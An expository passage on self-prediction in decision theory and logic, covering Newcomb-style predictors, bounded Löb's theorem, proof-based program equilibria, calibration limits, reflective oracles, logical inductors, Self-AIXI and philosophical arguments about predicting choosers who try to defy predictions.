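More computing power can cost an agent money. In a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing time than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program to find out whether box 2 contains $1,000,000. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box 2, so the agent takes both.

The predictor cannot run the agent, but it can use the same short argument to work out that an agent like this takes both boxes. It therefore leaves box 2 empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that provably took one box would get $1,000,000. The agent simulates the predictor correctly but then treats the prediction as fixed, even though it depends on how the agent chooses.

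*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal models with opposite results. Both use PA and ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. In both, the agent first looks for a proof of the best outcome, as modal UDT does.

In the model where the agent succeeds, it searches ZFC's proofs up to some length, and the predictor searches PA's proofs without a limit. The agent's run is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does. ZFC proves this and also proves that PA is sound. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, which implies that taking one box pays $1,000,000. The agent finds this proof and takes one box, and the predictor fills box 2. The agent never runs the predictor, because ZFC can prove that the prediction will be right.

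The other model swaps the theories and the limits, so the predictor searches ZFC's proofs up to some length and the agent can use every proof in PA. Since the predictor's run is finite, PA can prove what is in box 2. If box 2 is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000 and proves no larger amount for either action, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves box 2 empty.

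A commenter on the post pointed out that the losing agent's theory cannot prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. An agent with no reason to trust the predictor is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0" but not the same statement with $1,000,000.

Nesov proposes making the predictor's decision unpredictable to the agent. The predictor searches for a proof that the agent takes one box, and fills box 2 only if it finds one. The agent searches for proofs in its own theory for M steps, and takes both boxes if it finds a proof that the predictor will fill box 2. Finding such a proof would make the agent do the opposite of what the predictor has proved, so if both theories are sound, the agent never finds one in those M steps. It may still find a proof that the predictor fills box 2 *if* the agent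 takes one box, and it can act on that.

Wei Dai objected that if the predictor fills box 2, its run can be written out as a proof, and an agent that searches far enough must find this proof. Nesov answered that the agent does not search that far, because M is very small compared with what the agent could do and the agent decides as soon as it finds the conditional proof. If the plan works, the agent gets the $1,000,000 by leaving most of its computing power unused, which may also make it simple enough for the predictor to predict.

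Nesov did not prove that the plan works, and listed as an open problem a formal proof that the agent takes one box and that the predictor expects this. For the plan to work, the conditional proof has to be short enough for the agent to find within its limit, and the predictor has to prove in its own limited time that searching for M steps does not make the agent take both boxes. Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable. Nesov suggested that it might try to make all sorts of events unpredictable, as long as they remain predictable once we assume what the agent does, but left open whether this is possible.

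### Löb's theorem with limited proofs

The ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply to a program that only searches for proofs up to a fixed length. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* describes a FairBot that searches for proofs of length at most 10¹⁰⁰. This program can prove "if there is a short proof that I cooperate, I cooperate". But the theorem requires the same statement about proofs of any length, and a proof longer than the limit has no effect on the program.

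Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, solves this by treating the limit as a variable, a method that also appears in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let □ₖA mean that T has a proof of A with at most k characters, and let A(k) be a statement about the number k. The theorem is:

> If T proves, for all large k at once, that □ₖA(k) → A(k), then for every large enough k, T has a proof of A(k) with at most k characters.

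The proof follows the proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of the lengths. Let s = (log k)², which is much smaller than k when k is large. The diagonal lemma gives a statement Q(k) that T proves equivalent to "if □ₛQ(k), then A(k)". T can then reason as follows, for all large k at once:

1. Suppose □ₛQ(k), so that Q(k) has a proof with at most s characters.
2. T can check that proof with another proof of about p(s) characters, where p is a polynomial.
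3. Together, these give a proof of A(k). For large k it has fewer than k characters, so □ₖA(k).
4. By assumption, A(k) follows.

T has now proved "if □ₛQ(k), then A(k)", which is equivalent to Q(k). The same argument works for every large k, so proving a particular case only requires writing k into it, which takes about log k characters. For large k, Q(k) therefore has a proof with fewer than s characters. T can check this proof too, and so prove A(k) within the limit.

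The argument works only if numbers have short names and checking a proof doesn't take too many characters. Critch assumed that checking a proof takes a number of characters proportional to its length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit for a version of PA, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that this is enough. If p(s) were exactly s¹⁶ and nothing else added to the length, step 3 would require (log k)³² to be less than k. With logarithms to base 2, this holds once k is above 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The theorem guarantees that some threshold exists, but Duclaux and colleagues did not compute it.

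We can compare A_N with a limited version of Y, the program that does what T proves it will do. This version outputs 1 if it finds a proof of at most k characters that it outputs 1, and otherwise outputs 0. By Critch's theorem, such a proof exists if k is large enough, so the program outputs 1. A_N has the same instructions, with N as the limit, except that it looks for a proof that it outputs 0. Finding one would make it output 1, and the prediction would be false. A_N outputs 0 however large N is, and T can prove this, but only with a proof of more than N characters.

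Spurious proofs also occur when proof search is limited. DIMCID is a program that defects if it finds a short proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects needs only a short extension to prove this conditional, since it shows that the condition is false. So a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that when its limit is large, DIMCID defects against every program, even one that always cooperates. This refutes an example in a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who expected DIMCID to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* describes a similar program that defects against everyone, and concludes that infinite computing power does not cause such behaviour.

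### Programs that read each other's code

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is the current name for FairBot with a proof limit k. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when the two play each other. Duclaux and colleagues answered the question for their version of PA, in which the names of the two actions play symmetrical roles.

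Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa. Their searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the two programs take opposite actions. Because the theory is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

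Some match-ups depend on how long a proof that a search fails must be. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and CupodTrollBot's search had the same limit. If DupocBot can prove this, the theory can also prove its own consistency up to length about k in only about k characters. The known bounds don't settle whether such a short proof exists.

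This matters for PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself when it can use PA + Con(PA) to check how its opponent treats a program that always defects. A version with a single limit k cannot switch to a stronger theory. Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k, two copies of this version cooperate if there are proofs within the limit that certain searches fail, and otherwise both defect. The same is true when it plays against DupocBot. Nobody yet knows whether such proofs fit within the limit.

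Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code that verify these results in the proof assistant Lean. Duclaux and colleagues also studied a set of eight programs that get only partial information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that this information removes. In one series of experiments, each program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 0.8 to its opponent being one it would cooperate with under full information. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

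Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other instead of searching for proofs, provided that each one stops at random so that the chain of simulations ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) studies programs that, with a small probability ε, choose without looking at their opponent, and otherwise simulate it and respond to what it does. With ε = 0.1, a chain of simulations has ten levels on average. This method is easy to implement and works on opponents whose code is hard to interpret. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models that write programs that take their opponent's source code as input.

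## Predicting oneself with probabilities

A program that can run its predictor can make any definite prediction false. It can also react to a probability, even though "60% likely" is compatible with both outcomes.

Let P be a predictor that reads a program's text and always halts with a number from 0 to 1, its probability that the program outputs 1. The recursion theorem lets us write a threshold program, C, that uses its own text:

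```
run P on C's text to get a probability p
if p < 1/2: output 1
otherwise: output 0
```

| P's forecast | C's output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Every forecast P can make of C's output is off by at least 0.5. P does best by answering 0.5, which is also what someone who knew nothing about C might say. A slower predictor that has time to run C can forecast C's output with certainty, but its forecast for its own threshold program is also off by at least 0.5.

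### No forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

A single forecast of 0.5 is hard to call a mistake, whatever happens, so we need many forecasts to test probabilities. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if its probabilities match long-run frequencies, so that, for example, 30% of the events it considers 30% likely happen. He proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster, who starts with one probability distribution over all possible sequences of outcomes and updates it on the evidence, expects to be well calibrated.

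*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no such forecaster is well calibrated on every sequence. In the proof, the chance of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it. For instance, a forecast of 0.3 makes the chance of rain 0.8, so it rains on about 80% of the days with that forecast.

Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes a simpler version. It snows on a given day if and only if the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5, which is the threshold program run once a day. Belot credits the result to Oakes and to a comment that Dawid published with Oakes's paper.

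Suppose it snows exactly on the days when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 then never sees snow. If the forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, the average forecast is 0.5 and it snows on half the days, but it snows on every 0.49 day and on no 0.51 day. Belot's test compares the forecasts with the weather separately for days with forecasts below 0.5 and for all other days. No forecasting method passes this test on every sequence, however much computing power it has.

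Mark Schervish showed that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, and that some sequences make every computable forecaster fail. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be rare in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot answers that they are typical in a topological sense. If two players take turns extending a weather record, one of them can ruin the forecaster's calibration whatever the other does. So a Bayesian forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, even though it is not calibrated on topologically typical sequences.

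For self-prediction, whether the events depend on the forecast matters more than how common the bad sequences are. A program that reads its own forecast can be written to produce a bad sequence, whereas a forecast of snow doesn't affect whether it snows.

A forecaster can also choose its forecasts at random, which helps only if the weather can't depend on the forecast that comes out. Suppose the weather is fixed before the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. Then nothing can make snow fall only on the days with the lower forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra used this idea to show that a randomised forecaster can be calibrated on any sequence. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that this guarantee fails if we allow every efficient test that selects days using both past weather and forecasts.

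### When a self-consistent forecast exists

A forecast can affect the event it predicts and still be right. Suppose a traffic service announces a probability p that a road will be jammed, and drivers avoid the road more as p rises, so that the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8p.

| Forecast | Chance of a jam |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the chance that results from announcing it. Here we need p = 0.9 − 0.8p, so 1.8p = 0.9 and p = 0.5. The service can also find this forecast by repeated correction. If it starts with 0, the corrected forecasts are 0.9, 0.18, 0.756 and so on, each closer to 0.5 than the last. Repeated correction doesn't always work. If the chance of a jam were 1 − p, then 0.5 would still be self-consistent, but corrections starting from 0.2 would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

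A self-consistent forecast exists whenever the chance varies continuously with the forecast. The chance is at least 0 when the forecast is 0 and at most 1 when the forecast is 1, so by the intermediate value theorem, a graph of the chance against the forecast must meet the diagonal line where the two are equal. For several forecasts that affect one another, the same result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that every continuous function from lists of n probabilities to lists of n probabilities leaves some list unchanged.

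The threshold program has no self-consistent forecast because its response jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5. If we replace the jump with a steep slope, so that the chance falls from 1 at p = 0.499 to 0 at p = 0.501, 0.5 becomes self-consistent. The forecast has to be very precise, though, because a forecast of 0.4995 would make the chance 0.75.

We can also keep the jump and let the program behave randomly at exactly 0.5. The graph then includes a vertical line at p = 0.5, which crosses the diagonal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's theorem to cases like this, where one input can have a range of outputs.

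### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, put the randomness in the oracle. They consider machines that can toss coins and query an oracle. A query (M, p) asks whether machine M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, where M may itself use the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for every M that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1:

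- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

An ordinary halting oracle predicts programs that have no oracle. It can't predict every machine that uses the oracle, because such a machine could do the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

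Let L be a machine that queries (L, 1/2), outputs 0 if the answer is yes and outputs 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability of a yes, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, L would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and q would be 1, a contradiction. If q were above 1/2, the same reasoning would make q equal to 0, again a contradiction. So q is 1/2, and L outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss.

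With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 1/2, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.2, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.8. In both cases a forecast can be exactly right, because the machine's behaviour really is random. The oracle answers each query independently, so L can't learn the decisive answer by asking in advance.

A machine can estimate any other machine's probability as precisely as it likes by asking whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. But it can't confirm that a probability is exactly 1/2, because either answer to the first question is allowed when it is. A machine therefore can't react to its own exact probability.

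To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One gives the chance of a yes for each query, and the other gives the chance that each machine outputs 1. They then revise both lists by these rules:

- For a query (M, p), the new chance of a yes is 1 if M's listed chance is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if it is exactly p.
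- For a machine that has halted, the new chance is 1 if its output is 1 and 0 if its output is 0.
- For a machine whose next step is an ordinary calculation, the new chance is the one listed for the machine after that step.
- For a machine that is about to toss a coin or query the oracle, the new chance is the average of those listed for the two possible results, weighted by how likely each result is.

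If some allowed revision leaves both lists unchanged, the first list describes a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such lists exist. The theorem requires any mixture of two allowed revisions to be allowed too. It would not apply if the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold, because only the chances 0 and 1 would be allowed there, not mixtures of them.

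We still need to check that the second list matches the machines' actual behavior. Induction on the number of steps k shows that a machine's listed chance is at least the probability that it outputs 1 within k steps and at most the probability that it has not output 0 by then. If the machine halts with probability 1, both bounds converge to the probability that it outputs 1, so the listed chance equals that probability.

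A reflective oracle can list inexact probabilities for machines that may run forever. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle can list any probability from 0.3 to 0.5 for the output 1. If T is consistent, a version of the diagonal program D restricted to the outputs 0 and 1 never halts. The oracle can then list any probability from 0 to 1 for the output 1, so the listed probability need not show that D never halts.

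Fallenstein and colleagues also use the oracle to define agents that choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Suppose action 0 has an expected value of 0.8 and action 1 has 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent queries the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4. The oracle answers that this probability is below 1/2, so the agent takes action 0. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random.

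Reflective oracles let agents predict each other without endlessly simulating each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player's choice were fixed and the other could predict it, at least one of them would want to switch. With a reflective oracle, both choose heads with probability 1/2. In general, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it.

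However, the construction does not explain what "if I did a" means. It assumes that each agent already has a program for the result of each action. The agent can do without the chicken rule only because whoever supplies these programs has already solved the problem the rule was meant to handle.

No program can compute a reflective oracle. But Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can revise its estimates of the oracle's probabilities so that they converge to the right values. We may never know how close the current estimate is. Wyeth and colleagues note that some other reflective oracles are not limit-computable. A provability oracle is limit-computable, since a program can guess "no proof" and change its guess if it finds a proof.

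### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for assigning a probability to every sentence of a theory T and revising these probabilities each day as another program lists T's theorems. A computer can run the method, but far too slowly for practical use. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7.

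A trader is an efficiently computable strategy for buying and selling shares. The sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the price of a sentence that T proves stayed below 90 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day and make at least 10 cents on each. So the price of every theorem must approach $1.

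For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that T proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.5". If the price that day is 0.45, the sentence is true and buyers gain 55 cents a share. If the price is 0.55, the sentence is false and sellers gain 55 cents a share. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of χₙ converges to 0.5 as n grows. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the price converges to 0.8.

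This works because the number of shares a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the price. One trader might buy a share at 0.49, sell a share at 0.51 and trade proportionally less in between. At 0.5 it doesn't trade, so it can't profit. Other traders react over narrower ranges, such as 0.499 to 0.501. As more of them take part, the price has to be closer to 0.5.

The algorithm that sets the prices combines all the efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader, adding more of them each day. It then looks for prices at which this trader can't make a profit. The rule "raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, but keep it between 0 and 1" is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells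 only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches for an approximation that lets the trader gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits its total gain to $1.

Logical inductors are still subject to the limit on forecasting the threshold program. Each day, χₙ is either true or false, and its price is off by about 0.5. Logical inductors also fail Belot's test if we select the days when the price of χₙ is below 0.5, because χₙ is true on exactly those days. No trader can profit from this pattern, because doing so would require switching abruptly from buying to selling at a price of 0.5. The prices are accurate only under tests that respond continuously to them.

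### What a logical inductor knows about its own prices

Logical inductors can also assign probabilities to sentences about their own probabilities. Suppose an efficient program lists one sentence for each day, and consider the claim "today's probability for today's sentence is between 0.6 and 0.8". Once the inductor has learned the pattern, it gives this claim a probability close to 1 if the sentence's probability is 0.7, and close to 0 if it is 0.55. The theorem guarantees nothing when the sentence's probability is within a small margin of 0.6 or 0.8, though the margin shrinks to zero over time. The threshold sentences can't contradict the theorem because their probabilities end up inside such a margin.

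A logical inductor's probabilities also satisfy a form of self-trust. Its current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability being above 0.95, is roughly 0.95 or more, even if its current unconditional probability is low. Löb's theorem rules out the analogous property for proofs in T, since T can prove "if S is provable in T, then S" only for sentences S that it already proves.

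This trust has an exception. Suppose a sentence is equivalent to "the inductor's price for this sentence on a certain later day will be below 0.5". Given that the later price will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, and the inductor gives it a probability close to 0. Given only that the later price will be very close to 0.5, the inductor gives it a probability of about 0.5.

If T neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the probability that a logical inductor over T assigns to it converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. A consistent T can't settle "D outputs n" for any n, where D is the diagonal program, so each of these sentences has a positive limiting probability, even though D never outputs anything. These limits add up to at most 1, since D has at most one output.

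But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "D halts within f(n) steps" converges to 0. Similarly, the probability it assigns on day n to "T has no proof of a contradiction in at most f(n) symbols" converges to 1, while its probability for Con(T) never approaches 1. This matches T, which leaves open only the possibility that D halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

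Most of these guarantees apply only in the long run, and we can't compute how long that is. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and each level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if T proved the sentence. We could then decide whether T proves any given sentence by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day when the price was too low for a theorem. One of the searches would succeed, because the price of a sentence that T doesn't prove converges to something below 1. No algorithm can decide what T proves, so the program can't exist.

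Garrabrant and colleagues also stress that their algorithm makes no decisions and uses its resources inefficiently. Their work is a theory of what good probabilities about logical facts would look like, but we can't use it to get them by a deadline.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter, begins with a probability for every computable environment. It updates these probabilities based on what it observes and plans its actions to maximise expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI.

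In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Self-AIXI replaces most of this planning with predictions of its own behaviour. It has a probability distribution over policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and updates this distribution using the actions it has taken. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as the distribution predicts. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's.

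The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies the agent considers possible. Game theorists call this assumption a grain of truth. It is hard to guarantee because the agent's policy depends on its predictions about all the policies in the class, which can easily make its own policy too complicated to belong to the class.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle. Their class contains every policy that a machine with the oracle can carry out. It includes a mixture that gives some weight to each policy, which the agent can use as its self-model. It also includes a policy that chooses the best action according to that mixture, if it may break ties at random. A consistent self-model therefore exists. The environment may use the oracle too. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so the agent's policy can also be limit-computable.

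Wyeth and colleagues do not prove that this agent behaves like AIXI in the long run. Catt and colleagues' proof also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a condition nobody had shown to hold for any particular classes of policies and environments.

An agent can pass up a profitable investment because it wrongly predicts its own behaviour in a situation it never enters. For example, an agent can pay $1 to start a project, and once it has started, it can finish the project and receive $10. Its self-model gives only a 5% chance that it would finish. Starting therefore has an expected value of 50 cents, which is less than the $1 cost, so the agent never starts. If it did start, it would see that finishing pays $10, and would finish. The self-model is wrong about this, but it correctly predicts everything the agent does, so the agent's experience never corrects it.

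Occasional random actions can solve the problem, because the agent will eventually start a project and see what it does next. The agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) explores in this way. It predicts the reward that will follow each action, without modelling the environment separately. It usually takes the action with the best prediction, but sometimes picks one at random. Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin ε, they can choose the agent's settings so that its expected reward eventually comes within ε of the best possible. They call Catt and colleagues' extra assumptions ad hoc and use the same methods to prove that Self-AIXI is near-optimal without them. Their agent still needs a grain of truth, which they suggest a reflective oracle could provide.

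Self-AIXI keeps its predictions about itself separate from its predictions about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) criticises this because the agent does not consider itself part of the environment. The separation matters if, for example, the environment contains a copy of the agent. An agent with a joint model can treat its own action as evidence about what the copy will do, but an agent with two independent models can't. The paper uses reflective oracles, and a new variant it calls reflective universal inductors, to solve the grain-of-truth problem for its agents.

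The same tools apply when several agents predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues prove that some limit-computable strategies learn to play approximately best responses to each other in any computable game, even if the players do not know the game in advance. Each player uses Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acting on it for a while and then drawing again. The result requires all the players to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents but sensible for one agent that models both itself and its environment.

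### Choosing among several accurate forecasts

An event that reacts to forecasts may have more than one self-consistent forecast. Let K be a machine that queries (K, 1/2) and outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no. A reflective oracle may always answer yes to this query, always answer no or decide by tossing a fair coin, and its answers about K are correct in each case.

K resembles the program Y, which does what T proves it will do. Löb's theorem implies that Y halts, but no similar result determines what K does, and two reflective oracles can give different answers about K and both be correct.

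The choice of oracle can affect how well agents do. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get $2 each if both choose A, $1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The game has three Nash equilibria: both choose A, both choose B, or each independently chooses A with probability 1/3. For each equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that matches it. If the oracle leads both players to choose B, each predicts the other perfectly and can't gain by switching alone, but they get $1 each instead of $2.

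Forecasters can be rewarded for accuracy using the squared error, a common measure that equals (1 − p)² if an event forecast with probability p happens and p² if it does not. Suppose a student who forecasts a probability p of passing an exam has a 3p² − 2p³ chance of passing. The forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1 are all self-consistent, since each equals the resulting chance of passing. Their expected squared errors are 0, 0.25 and 0, so minimizing the error rules out 0.5 but leaves certain failure and certain success tied.

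Repeated correction doesn't give the student a good reason to choose one forecast over another either, because the outcome depends on the starting forecast. If the student starts with 0.4, the next forecasts are about 0.35 and 0.28, and they continue towards 0, whereas a start of 0.6 leads to about 0.65 and then towards 1.

Rewarding accuracy can lead a forecaster away from the only self-consistent forecast. Suppose a forecast p that a shop will run out of flour makes people stock up, so that the chance of running out is 0.1 + 0.5p. The expected squared error is then 0.1 + 0.3p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.2, which has an expected squared error of 0.16. Announcing 0 gets the best score, an expected squared error of 0.1. That forecast is wrong, since the chance of running out is still 0.1, but it scores better because it makes the event easier to predict.

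The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that an agent should choose its most productive self-consistent forecast. In its example of self-confidence, people who think they can improve will work at it and become more competent, while people who think they can't may give up, and both beliefs turn out to be true. But to compare the forecasts, an agent has to work out what would happen if it adopted each one, including those it will not adopt. This is again the problem of evaluating "if I did a", and the author admits to having no idea yet what a solution will look like.

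## What the results say about agents that model themselves

It is tempting to conclude from the diagonal program D that no agent can fully know its own behaviour. But D has some unusual features, and the argument needs all of them. For an agent that chooses between two or more actions, it goes like this:

1. The agent's beliefs are the theorems of T, which is Σ1-sound.
2. The agent can look up these beliefs before it acts.
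3. If it finds a belief that it will not take some action, it takes that action.
4. It has enough time to find any such belief.
5. So there is no action that the agent believes it will not take, and it never believes that it will take a particular one.

The conclusion follows for the same reason as it did for the chicken rule. A proof that the agent avoids some action would make the agent take it.

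### Which agents the argument covers

People's beliefs differ from the theorems of a formal theory because people contradict themselves, miss consequences of what they believe, and learn about themselves by noticing what they do. Someone who has ordered the same lunch a hundred times can expect to order it again without proving anything. An agent may also have beliefs that it doesn't use when it chooses. D searches only T's proofs, so an agent that runs D but also believes that T is consistent can correctly conclude that D will never output anything. The argument applies only to an agent that reacts to everything it believes. An agent whose beliefs are probabilities may have a self-consistent forecast of its own choice.

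An outside observer can predict a contrary agent as long as the agent doesn't learn the prediction. This is how T + Con(T) predicts D.

Most agents aren't contrary. If a program turns on a heater whenever the temperature is below 18 degrees, T can prove what it does at every temperature, and the program could look up the proof without trouble. The program Y even does what T proves it will do. Agents with the chicken rule are contrary because their designers made them so. Still, an agent that isn't contrary may be unable to predict itself. FindContradiction doesn't react to beliefs about itself, but if T is consistent, T can't prove that FindContradiction runs forever.

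The premise about time is the hardest to meet. D has time to find any belief about itself only because it never stops searching, so it never acts. If an ordinary contrary program does act, as R_N does, it must have stopped searching before it reached the proofs about its own output. The only agents that satisfy all four premises are therefore programs like D, which never act, and idealised agents with an oracle. For a contrary agent on a real computer, we can conclude only that it can't find a proof of what it will do in the time it spends looking for one.

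Agents that satisfy every premise still know a lot about themselves. T proves that if T is consistent, then D outputs nothing, and an agent with the chicken rule can often prove what it would get from each action.

### Predictions about people who want to defy them

Philosophers have argued about a similar limit on predicting people since the middle of the twentieth century. They started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim about a deterministic world, in which the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Laplace held that an intelligence that knew the laws and the position and motion of every particle could predict the whole future.

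Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor inside the world could completely predict its own future, even under classical physics. One of his reasons was that a predicting machine would have to describe itself, including its own work on the description. Another used Gödel's theorem to show that a machine can't always predict whether it will later be able to answer questions about the consistency of its own information. This argument is weak as a claim about physical behaviour, because we could build a machine that prints an error message whenever it receives such a question, and its response would be easy to predict.

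Donald MacKay (1960) asked what a person should believe about a prediction of their own choice. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of your brain that you will choose porridge over prunes. The prediction may be correct if you never hear it. But if you came to believe it, your brain would no longer be in the state the scientist described. MacKay concluded that onlookers could be right to accept the prediction while you had no reason to.

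The scientist could try to adjust the prediction for the effect of telling you. This need not lead to an endless series of corrections, though MacKay thought it would. If you always do what you are told you will do, "you will choose porridge" and "you will choose prunes" would each be correct if you heard it, but you don't have to accept either as a fact before you choose.

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) considers a chooser who wants to falsify whatever a predictor concludes, has all the predictor's information, and has time to work out what follows from it. The chooser can therefore work out the prediction without anyone announcing it. If the information implied that the chooser would take option 3, the chooser would work this out and take another option, so the information would have implied something false. Scriven concludes that accurate information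 about such a person can't imply any prediction of the choice.

Some readers objected that a person might not be free to defy a correct prediction. Scriven answered with an experiment. Someone announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched what an all-knowing predictor would have said is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one correct prediction. A third person could still predict the outcome if the chooser isn't trying to defy that person too. With three options, a chooser can defeat at most two different predictions at once.

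Scriven compared the result to Gödel's theorem, because each increase in the predictor's knowledge makes new predictions possible but leaves others impossible. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden assumption in the argument. The predictor has to follow the chooser's calculation and the chooser has to follow the predictor's, and Scriven assumes that both can have enough time to finish.

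Suppose that to work out what the other will do, each program needs more steps than the other has. If the predictor has 2,000 steps and the chooser has 1,000, the predictor finishes and is right, because the chooser can't work out the prediction in time. If we swap the numbers, the predictor can't finish and has to guess. No pair of numbers lets both finish, since a predictor that makes no mistakes would then have made a false prediction. Reversing its answer doesn't help the predictor, however many times it does so, because a chooser with enough time can work out the final answer too.

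Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some chooser that it can't predict. But they deny Scriven's intended conclusion that there is a chooser that no predictor can predict. The same distinction applies to formal theories and their diagonal programs.

Scriven could give the chooser unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever finish. They don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle. D is a chooser with unlimited time, and it never makes a choice.

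### A device that receives the prediction

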